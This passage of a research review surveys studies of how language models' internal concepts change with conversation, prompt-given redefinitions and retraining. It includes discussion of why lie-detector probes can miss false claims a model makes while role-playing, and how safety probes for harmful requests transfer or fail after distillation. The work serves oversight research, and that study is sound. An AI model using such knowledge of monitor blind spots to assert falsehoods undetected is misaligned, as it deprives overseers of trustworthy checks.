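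The opposite-day control rules out a direction that tracks whatever answer an instruction demands, but not one that tracks what the current speaker takes to be true. That direction wouldn't reverse on opposite day, because the speaker knows the answers are wrong, but it would reverse in the chakra conversation, where the speaker seems sincere. Researchers could test this by fitting a probe to many role-plays, with answers labelled by the facts, and applying it to a role-play on a new topic. If the probe still separated true answers from false ones, Gemma would still be representing the facts while contradicting them.

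Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used few conversations and few concepts, and asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. The main probe reads activations at the answer word, after the answer has been chosen, so the experiments can't show that the factuality direction influences which answer the model gives. The steering test used a different direction at a different position. They also don't know what mechanism causes the reversal.

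### Why might a gradual influence cause a sudden change?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account that fits the role-play reading well. They treat a prompt as evidence about which concept is guiding the text, such as a particular kind of speaker. Each example in the prompt adds evidence, while steering changes how probable the concept was to begin with. Their formula for the log-odds of the concept is

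log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b is the model's starting inclination, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the strength of the steering. The constant γ sets how much the examples count, a sets how much the steering counts, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%.

This example uses b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. The last column adds steering that contributes 2 to the log-odds.

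| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

The log-odds rise smoothly, but the probability stays low for a while and then climbs quickly. With steering, the concept becomes more likely than not after 4 examples instead of 16. A model can therefore appear to switch abruptly even though each message adds only a little evidence.

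Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They filled prompts with up to 128 questions, answered as someone with a certain trait would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the model would switch.

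The formula describes averages over many prompts in which every example points the same way, whereas a real conversation contains mixed evidence. Bigelow and colleagues also tested only concepts with two alternatives. In the formula, a given amount of steering always pushes the same way, however long the prompt is, so it can't account for the chakra conversation, after which the same direction pushed Gemma the opposite way. The two studies steered different concepts in different models, so the formula may hold for personality traits but fail for factual answers. Or some conversations may change what a direction does, which the formula doesn't allow for.

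### Do stated beliefs shift over long contexts?

Most users can't see a model's activations, so they would notice a shift only in what the model says or does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured such shifts in several of that year's leading models. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, then asked the question again.

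In some tasks, models debated another model or were sent arguments by a model trying to persuade them, for up to ten rounds. The topics were moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. In the other tasks, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched political figures and their publications online, then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control. The table shows how often the stated position changed. The persuasion figures come from attempts that relied on relevant facts.

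| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tasks, changed its position on 27.2% of questions after reading. Positions generally shifted towards the politics of the text. The research task had less effect, probably in part because the research software collected short excerpts and summaries and left out most of the full texts.

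These percentages count any change of answer, and some answers might have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice. This noise must be small for GPT-5 on political questions, since only 1.7% of its answers changed after research. For the moral and safety questions, there is no similarly low figure to show that the noise is small. Geng and colleagues also chose many of these questions because models disagreed about them, which made the answers unusually easy to shift.

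The researchers also measured behaviour by giving models a task and a choice of tools, each of which implied a position. GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases after debate. In the persuasion task, stated positions mostly changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who checks only what a model says after a short exchange could therefore miss later changes in what it does.

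To find out which parts of a text mattered, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. After conservative texts, Grok 4 still shifted in 83% to 90% of the selected cases, compared with 90% without masking. DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, but this is a drop of only three cases, from five to two out of 30. The overall viewpoint of a text may matter more than what it says about a given issue. This would fit the account of Bigelow and colleagues, since a book with 200 sentences missing still contains plenty of evidence about its author's politics.

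None of this shows that the models' concepts changed. Geng and colleagues did not examine activations, and a model can change its position on gun control without any change in its concept of gun control. Some shifts are also desirable, since a good research assistant should be able to change its answer after reading a good argument.

### What if the definition of "true" changes?

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, varied the definition of truth and left the activations alone. They drew on Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a rational belief should survive small changes in evidence. Their test, P-StaT, starts with a linear probe that separates true statements from everything else, including statements that are neither true nor false:

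- Unfamiliar statements use invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".
- Fictional statements come from well-known stories, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".
- Noise consists of random numbers with the same overall statistics as real activations.

They then relabelled one of these groups as true, refitted the probe and counted the true statements that it no longer classified as true. In the paper's first version, which covered 16 models, the counts give these rates of loss:

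| Group relabelled as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 2.3% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Fictional | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Noise | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% |

Unfamiliar statements did the most damage, but for cities they did hardly more damage than noise. Fictional statements did less damage than noise in two of the three domains. In a later version of the paper, which tested 21 models, the losses for refitted probes were almost always below 10%, so the 46.8% loss for word definitions probably depended on details of the first analysis.

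Dies and colleagues explain the ranking by familiarity. Bikini Bottom appears in the training data, and models represent statements about it separately from factual ones, whereas statements about Norminsk resemble factual statements that were missing from the training data. The distances between activations support this. For cities, false statements were 0.40 from true ones on average, unfamiliar statements 0.58 and fictional statements 2.28. A probe's boundary can shift to put a distant group on its other side with little effect on other statements, but doing the same for a nearby group makes the boundary cut through the true statements.

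In the later version, Dies and colleagues also tested the models' answers. They put the relabelled statements into the prompt as things to accept as true, then asked the model to judge other statements. When the prompt contained unfamiliar statements, the typical model no longer correctly judged about half to two-thirds of the statements it had judged correctly before, in two of the domains. A change of context can thus alter a model's judgments far more than relabelling alters a probe. The experiment did not test explicit redefinitions of words.

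### What follows for lie detectors and fixed probes?

A lie detector for a language model would flag assertions that the model represents as false. If its probe behaved like the one in Gemma, it would miss the false claims in the chakra conversation because it would score them as factual. Occasionally checking the probe against well-known facts would not reveal the problem, since Gemma's generic facts kept their positive margin throughout. The developer would need to check it with questions on the topic of the conversation whose answers they already know.

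Training on more varied contexts may help, but the opposite-day examples show that it can solve one problem and leave a similar one unsolved. How much lie detectors can improve depends partly on whether a model playing a role still represents the facts somewhere. If it does, a better probe could find them. Otherwise there is nothing for a probe to find, and the developer will have to check the model's claims against outside sources.

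*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and Sai Sumedh R., 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders implicitly assume that the concepts in a text occur independently from one token to the next and follow the same statistics throughout. But real activations come to involve more dimensions as a text goes on, and the correlations between concepts depend on context. The paper's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that is predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. In a long conversation about chakras, the predictable part might capture the accumulated topic and role, and the new part what the latest word adds. Separating them could make slow changes easier to see, but researchers would still have to test whether a direction for "factual" means the same thing at the end of the conversation as at the start.

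Another option is to take a claim out of the conversation and test it in an empty context. Gemma answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly in an empty context and none after the conversation. But this works only for claims that make sense on their own. A statement such as "I have deleted the file you asked about" can't be judged without the conversation, and developers often most want to verify a model's statements about its own actions.

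## Can a model adopt a new definition given in the prompt?

A glossary, a contract or the rules of a game can give a familiar word a temporary meaning. To follow such a definition, a model has to use the new meaning wherever the definition applies and the meaning it learned in training everywhere else. If a passage defines "doctor" as "forest", the model should connect "doctor" with trees when it answers questions about the passage, but still with hospitals in the next conversation.

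A definition in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't erase the prior meaning from the model. It could still replace that meaning in the activations while the model processes the prompt. It could also override the prior meaning, so that a probe could still find it but it no longer affected the answer. Or the prior meaning could still favor the old answer but have less influence than the definition. In that case, we should expect mistakes when the old association is strong or the definition is weak.

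### Redefining π

Early tests suggested that larger models were worse at following new definitions. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest for tasks at which language models get worse as they grow. One winning entry, by Xudong Shen, had 1,244 simple questions. For example, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π, and the model chooses between 4 and 3. In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above the 50% expected from guessing, while more than half of the largest scored at or below it.

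McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Most models in the contest had also been trained only to predict text. Very little text treats π as 462, so for such a model "3" may have been a sensible prediction even after the redefinition.

Similar failures appeared in other subjects. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested models on Python programs that swap the names of two built-in functions, so that "len" prints and "print" measures length. The correct way to print the length of x is then len(print(x)), but large models preferred the usual print(len(x)). Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave physical constants and units new values. Larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt or the answer format affected the results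 but didn't stop models from falling back on memorised values. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, describe the same kind of failure on 30 logic and digital circuit problems in which the prompt redefines an operator or a gate.

When a model answers incorrectly after being given a new definition, it may never have formed the new meaning, or it may have formed it and then not used it. Researchers have to look at the activations to tell these two failures apart.

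### Learning a new structure from examples

A prompt can convey a new meaning without stating it, by using words in a new pattern. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. The prompt listed only the words visited by a random walk, which moved to a neighbouring word at each step, and never mentioned the grid. Llama-3.1-8B then had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. In another version, the words lay on a ring and the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours.

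After enough of this text, the average activations themselves formed a grid or a ring. The change was strongest in later layers. "Apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of one ring. Their activations were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite at layer 26.

Park and colleagues measured the change with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" lie in a row in that order, and each activation is a single number. If "apple" is at 0, "car" at 5 and "bird" at 1, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 1 + 1 = 2. The energy would also be low if all the words collapsed onto one point, but the words stayed distinct. The results were similar, though noisier, after the researchers rescaled the activations to rule out such a collapse.

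The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggests that the structure formed before the model could make good use of it. A model could also do this task without any map, by finding an earlier occurrence of the last word and copying a word that followed it. On a ring of 50 words, a given word has a 1 − (49/50)¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of appearing in 100 random words, so the accuracy of this strategy would rise quickly at first and then level off. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly and then fast, which rules out the simplest kind of copying, though not every strategy that relies on earlier pairs.

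Representations of words that already had a strong structure were harder to rearrange. Park and colleagues placed the seven days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The two directions along which the activations varied most still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough examples the model predicted the new neighbours well, even though the new order accounted for less of the variation in its activations.

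### Can the model use what it has formed?

A structure can be clearly visible in a model's activations and still be of little use to the model. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert if it can be decoded but has no causal effect on the response. They repeated the grid experiment, along with a version that puts the words in a line, on three sizes of Gemma 3 and on OLMo-2-13B.

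In one condition, the random walk was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The second condition adds little more than an instruction and a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. Models reliably chose a valid neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second, and longer walks didn't solve this. The grid was about equally clear in the activations in both conditions, and if anything slightly clearer in the second.

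In a second task, the models saw the walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two rows below it. They then had to apply the rule to a word that the examples had not covered. On a grid of 16 words, the models got about 40% right. On the easier rule of moving down one row, a model would get about 30% right by picking any neighbour it had seen in the walk.

When Lepori and colleagues gave the coordinates of each word in the prompt, some of the models got more than 75% right on the same grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The activations for words in the examples of the rule reflected the grid less faithfully than those for the same words during the walk. This suggests that the models did worse without the coordinates because the new structure weakened as soon as the text moved on to something else. The leading reasoning models, which write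 out long chains of intermediate steps, succeeded at the second task only some of the time.

### Stating a new order

Models' representations of the weekdays rearranged much more completely when the prompt gave an explicit rule. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that they were working with a redefined calendar, that the normal order did not apply, and that the only valid order was the one in a list. They then asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered.

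For each day, they averaged these activations over many questions. They then used representational similarity analysis, as Cacioli did for numbers, with one template for the ordinary week and one for the new order. Each template counts the steps between two days around the ring. Suppose the new order is Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Thursday, and then Wednesday again:

| Pair | Steps in the ordinary week | Steps in the new order |
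|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 1 | 3 |
| Saturday and Tuesday | 3 | 1 |
| Wednesday and Thursday | 1 | 1 |

If the activations follow the new order, Saturday should be close to Tuesday, and Tuesday should be far from Wednesday. The score is the rank correlation between the measured distances and the template.

For days of the week, Gemma-31B's scores over ten scrambled orders averaged +0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the ordinary one. Random scrambles are unrelated to the ordinary week on average, so we should expect a score near zero if no trace of the old order remained at that point. Months (+0.81 and +0.05) and the hours on a clock (+0.82 and −0.05) gave similar results. When the prompt gave the ordinary order instead, the scores for days were −0.10 for the scrambled order and +0.87 for the ordinary one.

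The questions about steps might have created the order that David and Fomin measured, so they also used prompts that only mentioned a day or put it in a short story. The new order still scored higher than the old one, by 0.52 and 0.46 respectively in Gemma-31B and by 0.41 for both kinds of prompt in Qwen-27B.

A rule could also change the kind of structure. When the prompt arranged the weekdays in a family tree, with some days as the "parents" of others, the days' activations grouped by generation and the ring disappeared. The correlation with depth in the tree was 0.67 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B. The shape only loosely resembled a tree, though. Trees made from unrelated nouns produced the same grouping, but in those trees parents and their children were the pairs furthest apart, and David and Fomin don't claim that the activations reproduce the branches faithfully.

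Small changes in the rule also mattered. When the list didn't say that the last day leads back to the first, these two days were about twice as far apart in Gemma-31B as neighbouring days usually were. Stating that they were neighbours reduced the ratio to 1.09. Naming the two days together without saying how they were related had no such effect, so the model was responding to the stated relation and not only to the words appearing together.

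Not every model rearranged the days. The table shows the scores for the ordinary order and the new one, from the smallest model in each family to the largest:

| Model | Days: ordinary | Days: new | Months: ordinary | Months: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-27B | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-E2B | −0.06 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
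| Gemma-E4B | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-12B | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-31B | −0.03 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 for the new order of days. David and Fomin conclude that a clean result depends on scale, and the largest model in each family did score highest. But even the smallest Gemma model dropped the ordinary week, while Qwen-9B kept the ordinary week even though it adopted a new order for the months. Qwen-4B also did better than Qwen-9B on days, so although size clearly helps, it doesn't explain these differences on its own.

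The trend is still the reverse of the one in the π test, where larger models did worse. Here the largest models also answered questions about the next day perfectly, while weaker ones tended to revert to the ordinary week. These models are newer, and all the main ones had been trained to follow instructions. The prompt was also much more emphatic than "Redefine π as 462", with an explicit statement that the normal order didn't apply.

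### Does the model use the ring?

David and Fomin used activation patching to test whether the new order affects the answer. They asked for the day after one weekday but replaced that day's activation with another day's from the same prompt. For example, the question might be about Wednesday and the replacement from Saturday, for which the answer would be "Tuesday" under the new order above and "Sunday" under the ordinary order. Gemma-31B always answered for the replacement day. A random activation of the same length produced the required change only 14% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

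David and Fomin conclude that the model computes its answer through a map it built from the prompt. The experiment shows that the model combines the day's identity with whichever order the prompt has set. It doesn't show that the model uses the ring, because the patch replaces the day and not its position on the ring, as they acknowledge. A model that looked for "Saturday" in the list and copied the next item would give the same answers.

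Two of their other results fit this simpler account quite well. Gemma-31B was always right about the next day in the new order, but when it had to answer immediately, its accuracy over one to six steps averaged only 57%. It answered the same questions about the ordinary week almost perfectly, and it got all the new-order questions right when it worked through the list one step at a time. In Qwen-9B, patching at the most effective layer produced the answer that fitted the new order 89% of the time, even though the model's activations at the end of the prompt still resembled the ordinary week. A model can therefore follow a new order without rearranging its representation of the days to match, much as Llama represents the months in a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers.

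### Why do the two lines of work seem to disagree?

Park and colleagues found that the ordinary order of the week dominated the activations, while David and Fomin found that it vanished. Much of this disagreement probably comes from measuring at different tokens. Park and colleagues averaged activations at the weekday words, and David and Fomin used the last token of the prompt. When David and Fomin measured Gemma-31B at several points in the question, activations at the weekday word still showed the ordinary order, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. This suggests that a word keeps its usual representation where it occurs, and later tokens combine that representation with the rule.

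The choice of model also matters. Park and colleagues' main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, and David and Fomin found almost no trace of the new order in a model of that name. If David and Fomin had tested only Llama, they would have reached a very different conclusion.

The remaining difference is between examples and a rule. A random walk shows which words are neighbours but doesn't indicate that the ordinary week no longer applies, so a model may keep using it. The coordinates in Lepori and colleagues' control also helped models much more than a walk did, although those words had no strong existing order for the models to override. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time. An experiment would settle most of the question if it gave Gemma-31B the same scrambled week as a rule and as a random walk, and took measurements for each version at the weekday and at the end of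 the prompt.

### What remains of the old meaning?

Even when a model gives the right answer, the old meaning can make that answer less probable. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this with a method modelled on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and find it harder if the word names another colour.

One of Wang's prompts states that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", and the tempting one is "hospital". The margin between them is

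S = ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital).

A low margin could simply mean that the model assigns "forest" a low probability. Wang therefore compared it with the margin on prompts that replace "doctor" with a bland word such as "class" but keep "forest" and "hospital". The interference is the average margin with bland words minus the margin with "doctor". For the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the margins were 16.64 and 8.03, so the interference was 8.61.

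"Forest" was about 17 million times as likely as "hospital" after a bland word, but only about 3,000 times as likely after "doctor". The model would almost never answer "hospital" in either case, so a test that only counted right answers would show no difference. But in a longer or less explicit prompt, the definition may give the right answer a much smaller lead, and a drop of this size could then change the model's answer.

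Wang tested 176 words with four ways of phrasing the definition. Average interference was positive in all 11 models (1 to 9 billion parameters), ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. The "doctor" example is therefore unusually strong. The table shows the averages for four kinds of redefinition, and its last column converts them into the factor by which the old association typically reduced the odds of the new answer.

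| Kind of redefinition | Example | Tempting answer | Interference | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 3 |
| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 53 |
| Another sense or entity | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 14 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 13 |

Unrelated meanings cause the most trouble, which seems natural because many people already use "jaguar" for a car and "thread" for a process. The low figure for opposites is harder to interpret because those prompts asked for a synonym, while the others asked for any related word.

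Interference also depended on how the prompt presented the definition, averaging 3.15 for a rule in a game and 1.75 for a convention in a technical document. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions also showed less interference. This is again the opposite of the trend in the π test, although Wang's models cover only a narrow range of sizes.

### What restores the new meaning?

Wang then tried to undo the interference by patching. For each prompt, activations from the version with a bland word replaced those in the version with the familiar word, at one or more of three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the defined word again in the question. The measure of success was

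R = (patched margin − original margin) / (bland-word margin − original margin).

If the original margin is 6, the margin with a bland word is 10 and patching raises it to 9, then R is 3/4.

Patching all three positions gave an average R between 0.92 and 1.06 in five small models, close to full recovery. The best pair of positions, the defined word in the definition and in the question, gave only 0.59 to 0.89 at the same layers. These are the only two words that differ between the prompts, so patching them is close to swapping the familiar word for the bland one. The third position holds the same word in both prompts, for instance "big" in "small means big". Patching it as well raised R, which suggests that the familiar word had affected how the model represented the new meaning.

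A further test replaced the activation of the new meaning with one from a different definition. Recovery then fell in all 142 cases. The raw scores from which Gemma-2-2B computes its probabilities show what happened:

| Source of the patch for the new meaning | Change in score of the correct answer | Change in score of the tempting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same definition | +0.17 | −3.72 |
| Different definition | −8.04 | −6.02 |

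Both patches weakened the tempting answer. The unsuccessful patch weakened it more, but failed because it weakened the correct answer even further. A developer who tried to enforce definitions by suppressing old associations could therefore get worse answers even if the suppression worked.

However, the second patch also introduced a different word. If the activation for "big" is replaced with one for "cold", it isn't surprising that the model loses information about "big". Wang notes that a better control would use a different definition with the same new meaning. All of these tests also used opposites, which caused the least interference, so the results may not explain what happens with "doctor" and "forest".

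### How durable is a definition?

A single sentence after a definition can reverse its effect. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. They measured which of the two words the model would use to complete a sentence.

If "letter" is to mean "mouse", for instance, the sentence might be "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Averaged over all pairs, the definition raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" here) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%. Goworek and Dubossarsky then put one more sentence between the definition and the question, without saying that it had anything to do with either:

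| Definition | Sentence that follows | Effect on the model's preference |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| "letter" means "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reverses, from "letter" back to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reverses, from "mouse" to "letter" |
| "mouse" means "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Weakens the preference for "mouse" without reversing it |

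The same sentences had little effect without a definition, so they didn't teach the model a new meaning on their own. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats a definition as evidence, which later usage can revise.

Some of these reversals are not really mistakes, because the instruction concerns how the model should read a word, while the test measures which word it writes. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" leaves "The cat chased the tiny gray mouse" correct, just as a contract that defines "day" as a working day doesn't forbid anyone from writing "working day". One of the alternative wordings told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it used them, and the overall pattern was the same. At least part of the effect may therefore come from the model repeating or imitating words in the prompt. The results cover only the next word from one model,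 and they can't show what happened to either concept inside it.

### Is the old concept replaced, overridden or outvoted?

In these experiments, the new definition seems to mostly override the old concept. What remains of the old concept still favors the old answer, but usually not enough to determine the model's response. The case for full replacement is weak. It rests on the largest models' near-zero score for the ordinary week, measured at the end of the prompt, but the ordinary order was still present at the weekday itself. The score also covers only the order of the days, so a model could drop the ordinary order completely and still associate Saturday with football.

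Wang's data give a rough estimate of how much the old meaning still affects a model after a redefinition. Models that had more strongly preferred "hospital" to "forest" as a word related to "doctor" showed more interference afterwards, by about 0.11 units overall for each extra unit of preference. The increase would be zero if the new definition had replaced or fully overridden the old meaning. It would be about one unit if the definition had merely added evidence to an old preference that kept its full weight, as a starting inclination does in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. There was no clear relationship when words were redefined as their opposites, but for the other three kinds of redefinition the increase was 0.15 to 0.20 units.

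By this estimate, the old preference keeps roughly a tenth to a fifth of its usual influence. The true share may well be higher. Measuring the preference from a single prompt is noisy, which makes the relationship look weaker, and part of the preference reflects how common the two words are, which also affects the prompts with bland words. No one has run this test on models as large as Gemma-31B, where the remaining influence could be smaller.

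A small remainder of the old meaning can still determine the answer if the new definition is also weak. This may be what happened with π in 2023, when a four-word instruction had to override the models' extremely strong association. Goworek and Dubossarsky's results show that ordinary text can also weaken a definition that no one has withdrawn.

Much less is known about whether models keep using a word's prior meaning where the new definition doesn't apply. Wang asked only about words that the definition covered, and David and Fomin compared the two calendars in separate prompts. One of Goworek and Dubossarsky's wordings limited the definition to the next sentence, so the definition should have lapsed whenever another sentence came before the question. They report the same general pattern as for the other wordings, which suggests that the limit had little effect on the model. A proper test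 would define a word in one part of a document and include questions about its use both there and in the rest.

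## What happens to a model's concepts when its weights are changed?

A definition in a prompt lasts only for that conversation, but a change to a model's weights affects every later conversation. Developers usually change the weights of a finished model by finetuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some task. They usually do this to make the model more useful, but the training can also change the model's concepts as a side effect.

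### Do old probes work on new models?

A developer who has trained a probe to flag harmful requests would like to keep using it on new versions of the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes still work after such a change, using four base models with two successors each. One successor was an instruction-tuned version from the base model's own developer. The other was a reasoning model made by distillation, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger one. The text here was 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had curated with its R1 model.

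Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Each probe then scored types of prompt it had not seen in training. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. The rotation is the angle between the base model's direction from "safe" to "unsafe" and the distilled model's.

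| Base model | Old probe on base model | Old probe on distilled model | New probe on distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The old probe did about as well on the distilled models as on the base models, even though the direction had turned by more than 30 degrees. On the instruction-tuned models, the direction turned by 17 to 34 degrees and the AUC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. Changes were also small on prompts from a second source. Small losses are still possible, since the uncertainty for Qwen2.5-Math-7B allows a drop of about 0.045.

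The rotation did little harm partly because a probe responds only to movement along its own direction. Suppose the old probe is (1, 0), with unsafe prompts around (1, 0) and safe ones around (−1, 0). If retraining moves them to (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6), the line between them turns by 31 degrees, but the old probe still scores them 1 and −1. If the whole space turned by 31 degrees instead, the scores would shrink to 0.86 and −0.86. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles alone. Some of the rotation was therefore probably in directions that don't affect the old probe's scores, although this pattern comes from only four models.

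AUC also falls slightly when the classes become a little less separated. If the classes form two round clusters and their separation shrinks by 14%, an AUC of 0.93 falls only to about 0.90.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as it rotated the safety direction, so the concept of a harmful request did not shift unusually far.

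A monitor can keep its AUC and still become much less useful, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, while a working monitor also needs a threshold above which it flags a request. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A developer who reused both the probe and its threshold on a distilled model would block more harmless requests.

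In at least some of the models, the probe also seems to have picked up mostly how dangerous a request sounds, so the concept that stayed decodable may not be harmfulness. On the second set of prompts, the base models' probes reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, and the lowest of these is close to the 0.64 reached by a classifier that saw only the text.

### Does reinforcement learning move concepts further?

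In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found a much larger rotation in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Nabi compared it with a public version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on school maths problems, giving both versions 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions and looking for the direction that separates the two groups.

The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across the 28 layers (an angle of about 63 degrees) and fell to 0.17 (about 80 degrees) in one of the middle layers. A new probe fitted to the retrained model still separated the groups with an AUC of 1.00, the same as in the original model.

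This is weaker evidence about concepts than it first appears, because a classifier that only counted words in the prompts reached an AUC of 0.99. Any model that represents the vocabulary of maths problems would therefore pass the test. Nabi never applied the old probe to the retrained model, so we don't know whether that probe would have failed. The two groups of prompts were also so far apart that half the separation could disappear and a probe would still rank most prompts correctly.

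It is also unclear how much of the movement reinforcement learning caused. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that activations had barely changed in four other models trained by reinforcement learning, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 between the old and new activations for the same prompt. In Nabi's comparison, the figure was 0.49 at the last layer. The difference could come from the size of the model, the training recipe or some other mismatch between the two versions that Nabi compared. Evidently, the type of training method alone does not reliably predict how far a model's representations will move.

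### When does a probe need refitting?

Of the five senses of stability, only decodability has fairly good evidence of surviving retraining. Concept directions rotated in both studies, except in Tsatsos's reinforcement-learning runs. Neither study tested whether concepts kept their distances from one another, their effect on behaviour or their boundaries.

Other work gives some reason for caution about the last two. One study that Tsatsos reviews found that a base model's dictionary features remain relevant in its chat version but respond to different patterns of text. Another found that some training methods give a model a new mechanism for refusing requests, so a direction that controlled refusal before training might not control it afterwards.

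To decide whether to refit, a developer can compare the old probe with a newly fitted one on labelled examples not used to fit either one. The angle of rotation can't replace this test. In Tsatsos's data, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for the four largest rotations, and rose by 0.006 and 0.027 for the two smallest. A new probe beat the old one by 0.006 to 0.033 in all eight successors, so refitting usually helped a little even when the old probe still worked. If the two probes perform almost equally well, resetting the old probe's threshold may be enough.

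A probe refitted after retraining learns from the developer's labels, so it can restore the developer's category without showing whether the model's own boundary has moved. If the retrained model now treats requests about lock-picking as harmless, the new probe may still learn to flag them, as long as the activations distinguish them from other requests.

Developers can also try to limit the movement during training. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty for changing how each weight matrix acts on the input directions it amplifies most. Ordinary finetuning on maths lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six tests of other abilities from 54.1 to 52.7, while finetuning with the penalty lowered it to 53.4. The penalty would not necessarily keep old probes working, because it protects whole matrices and not the direction of any one concept.

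### Can training implant a belief?

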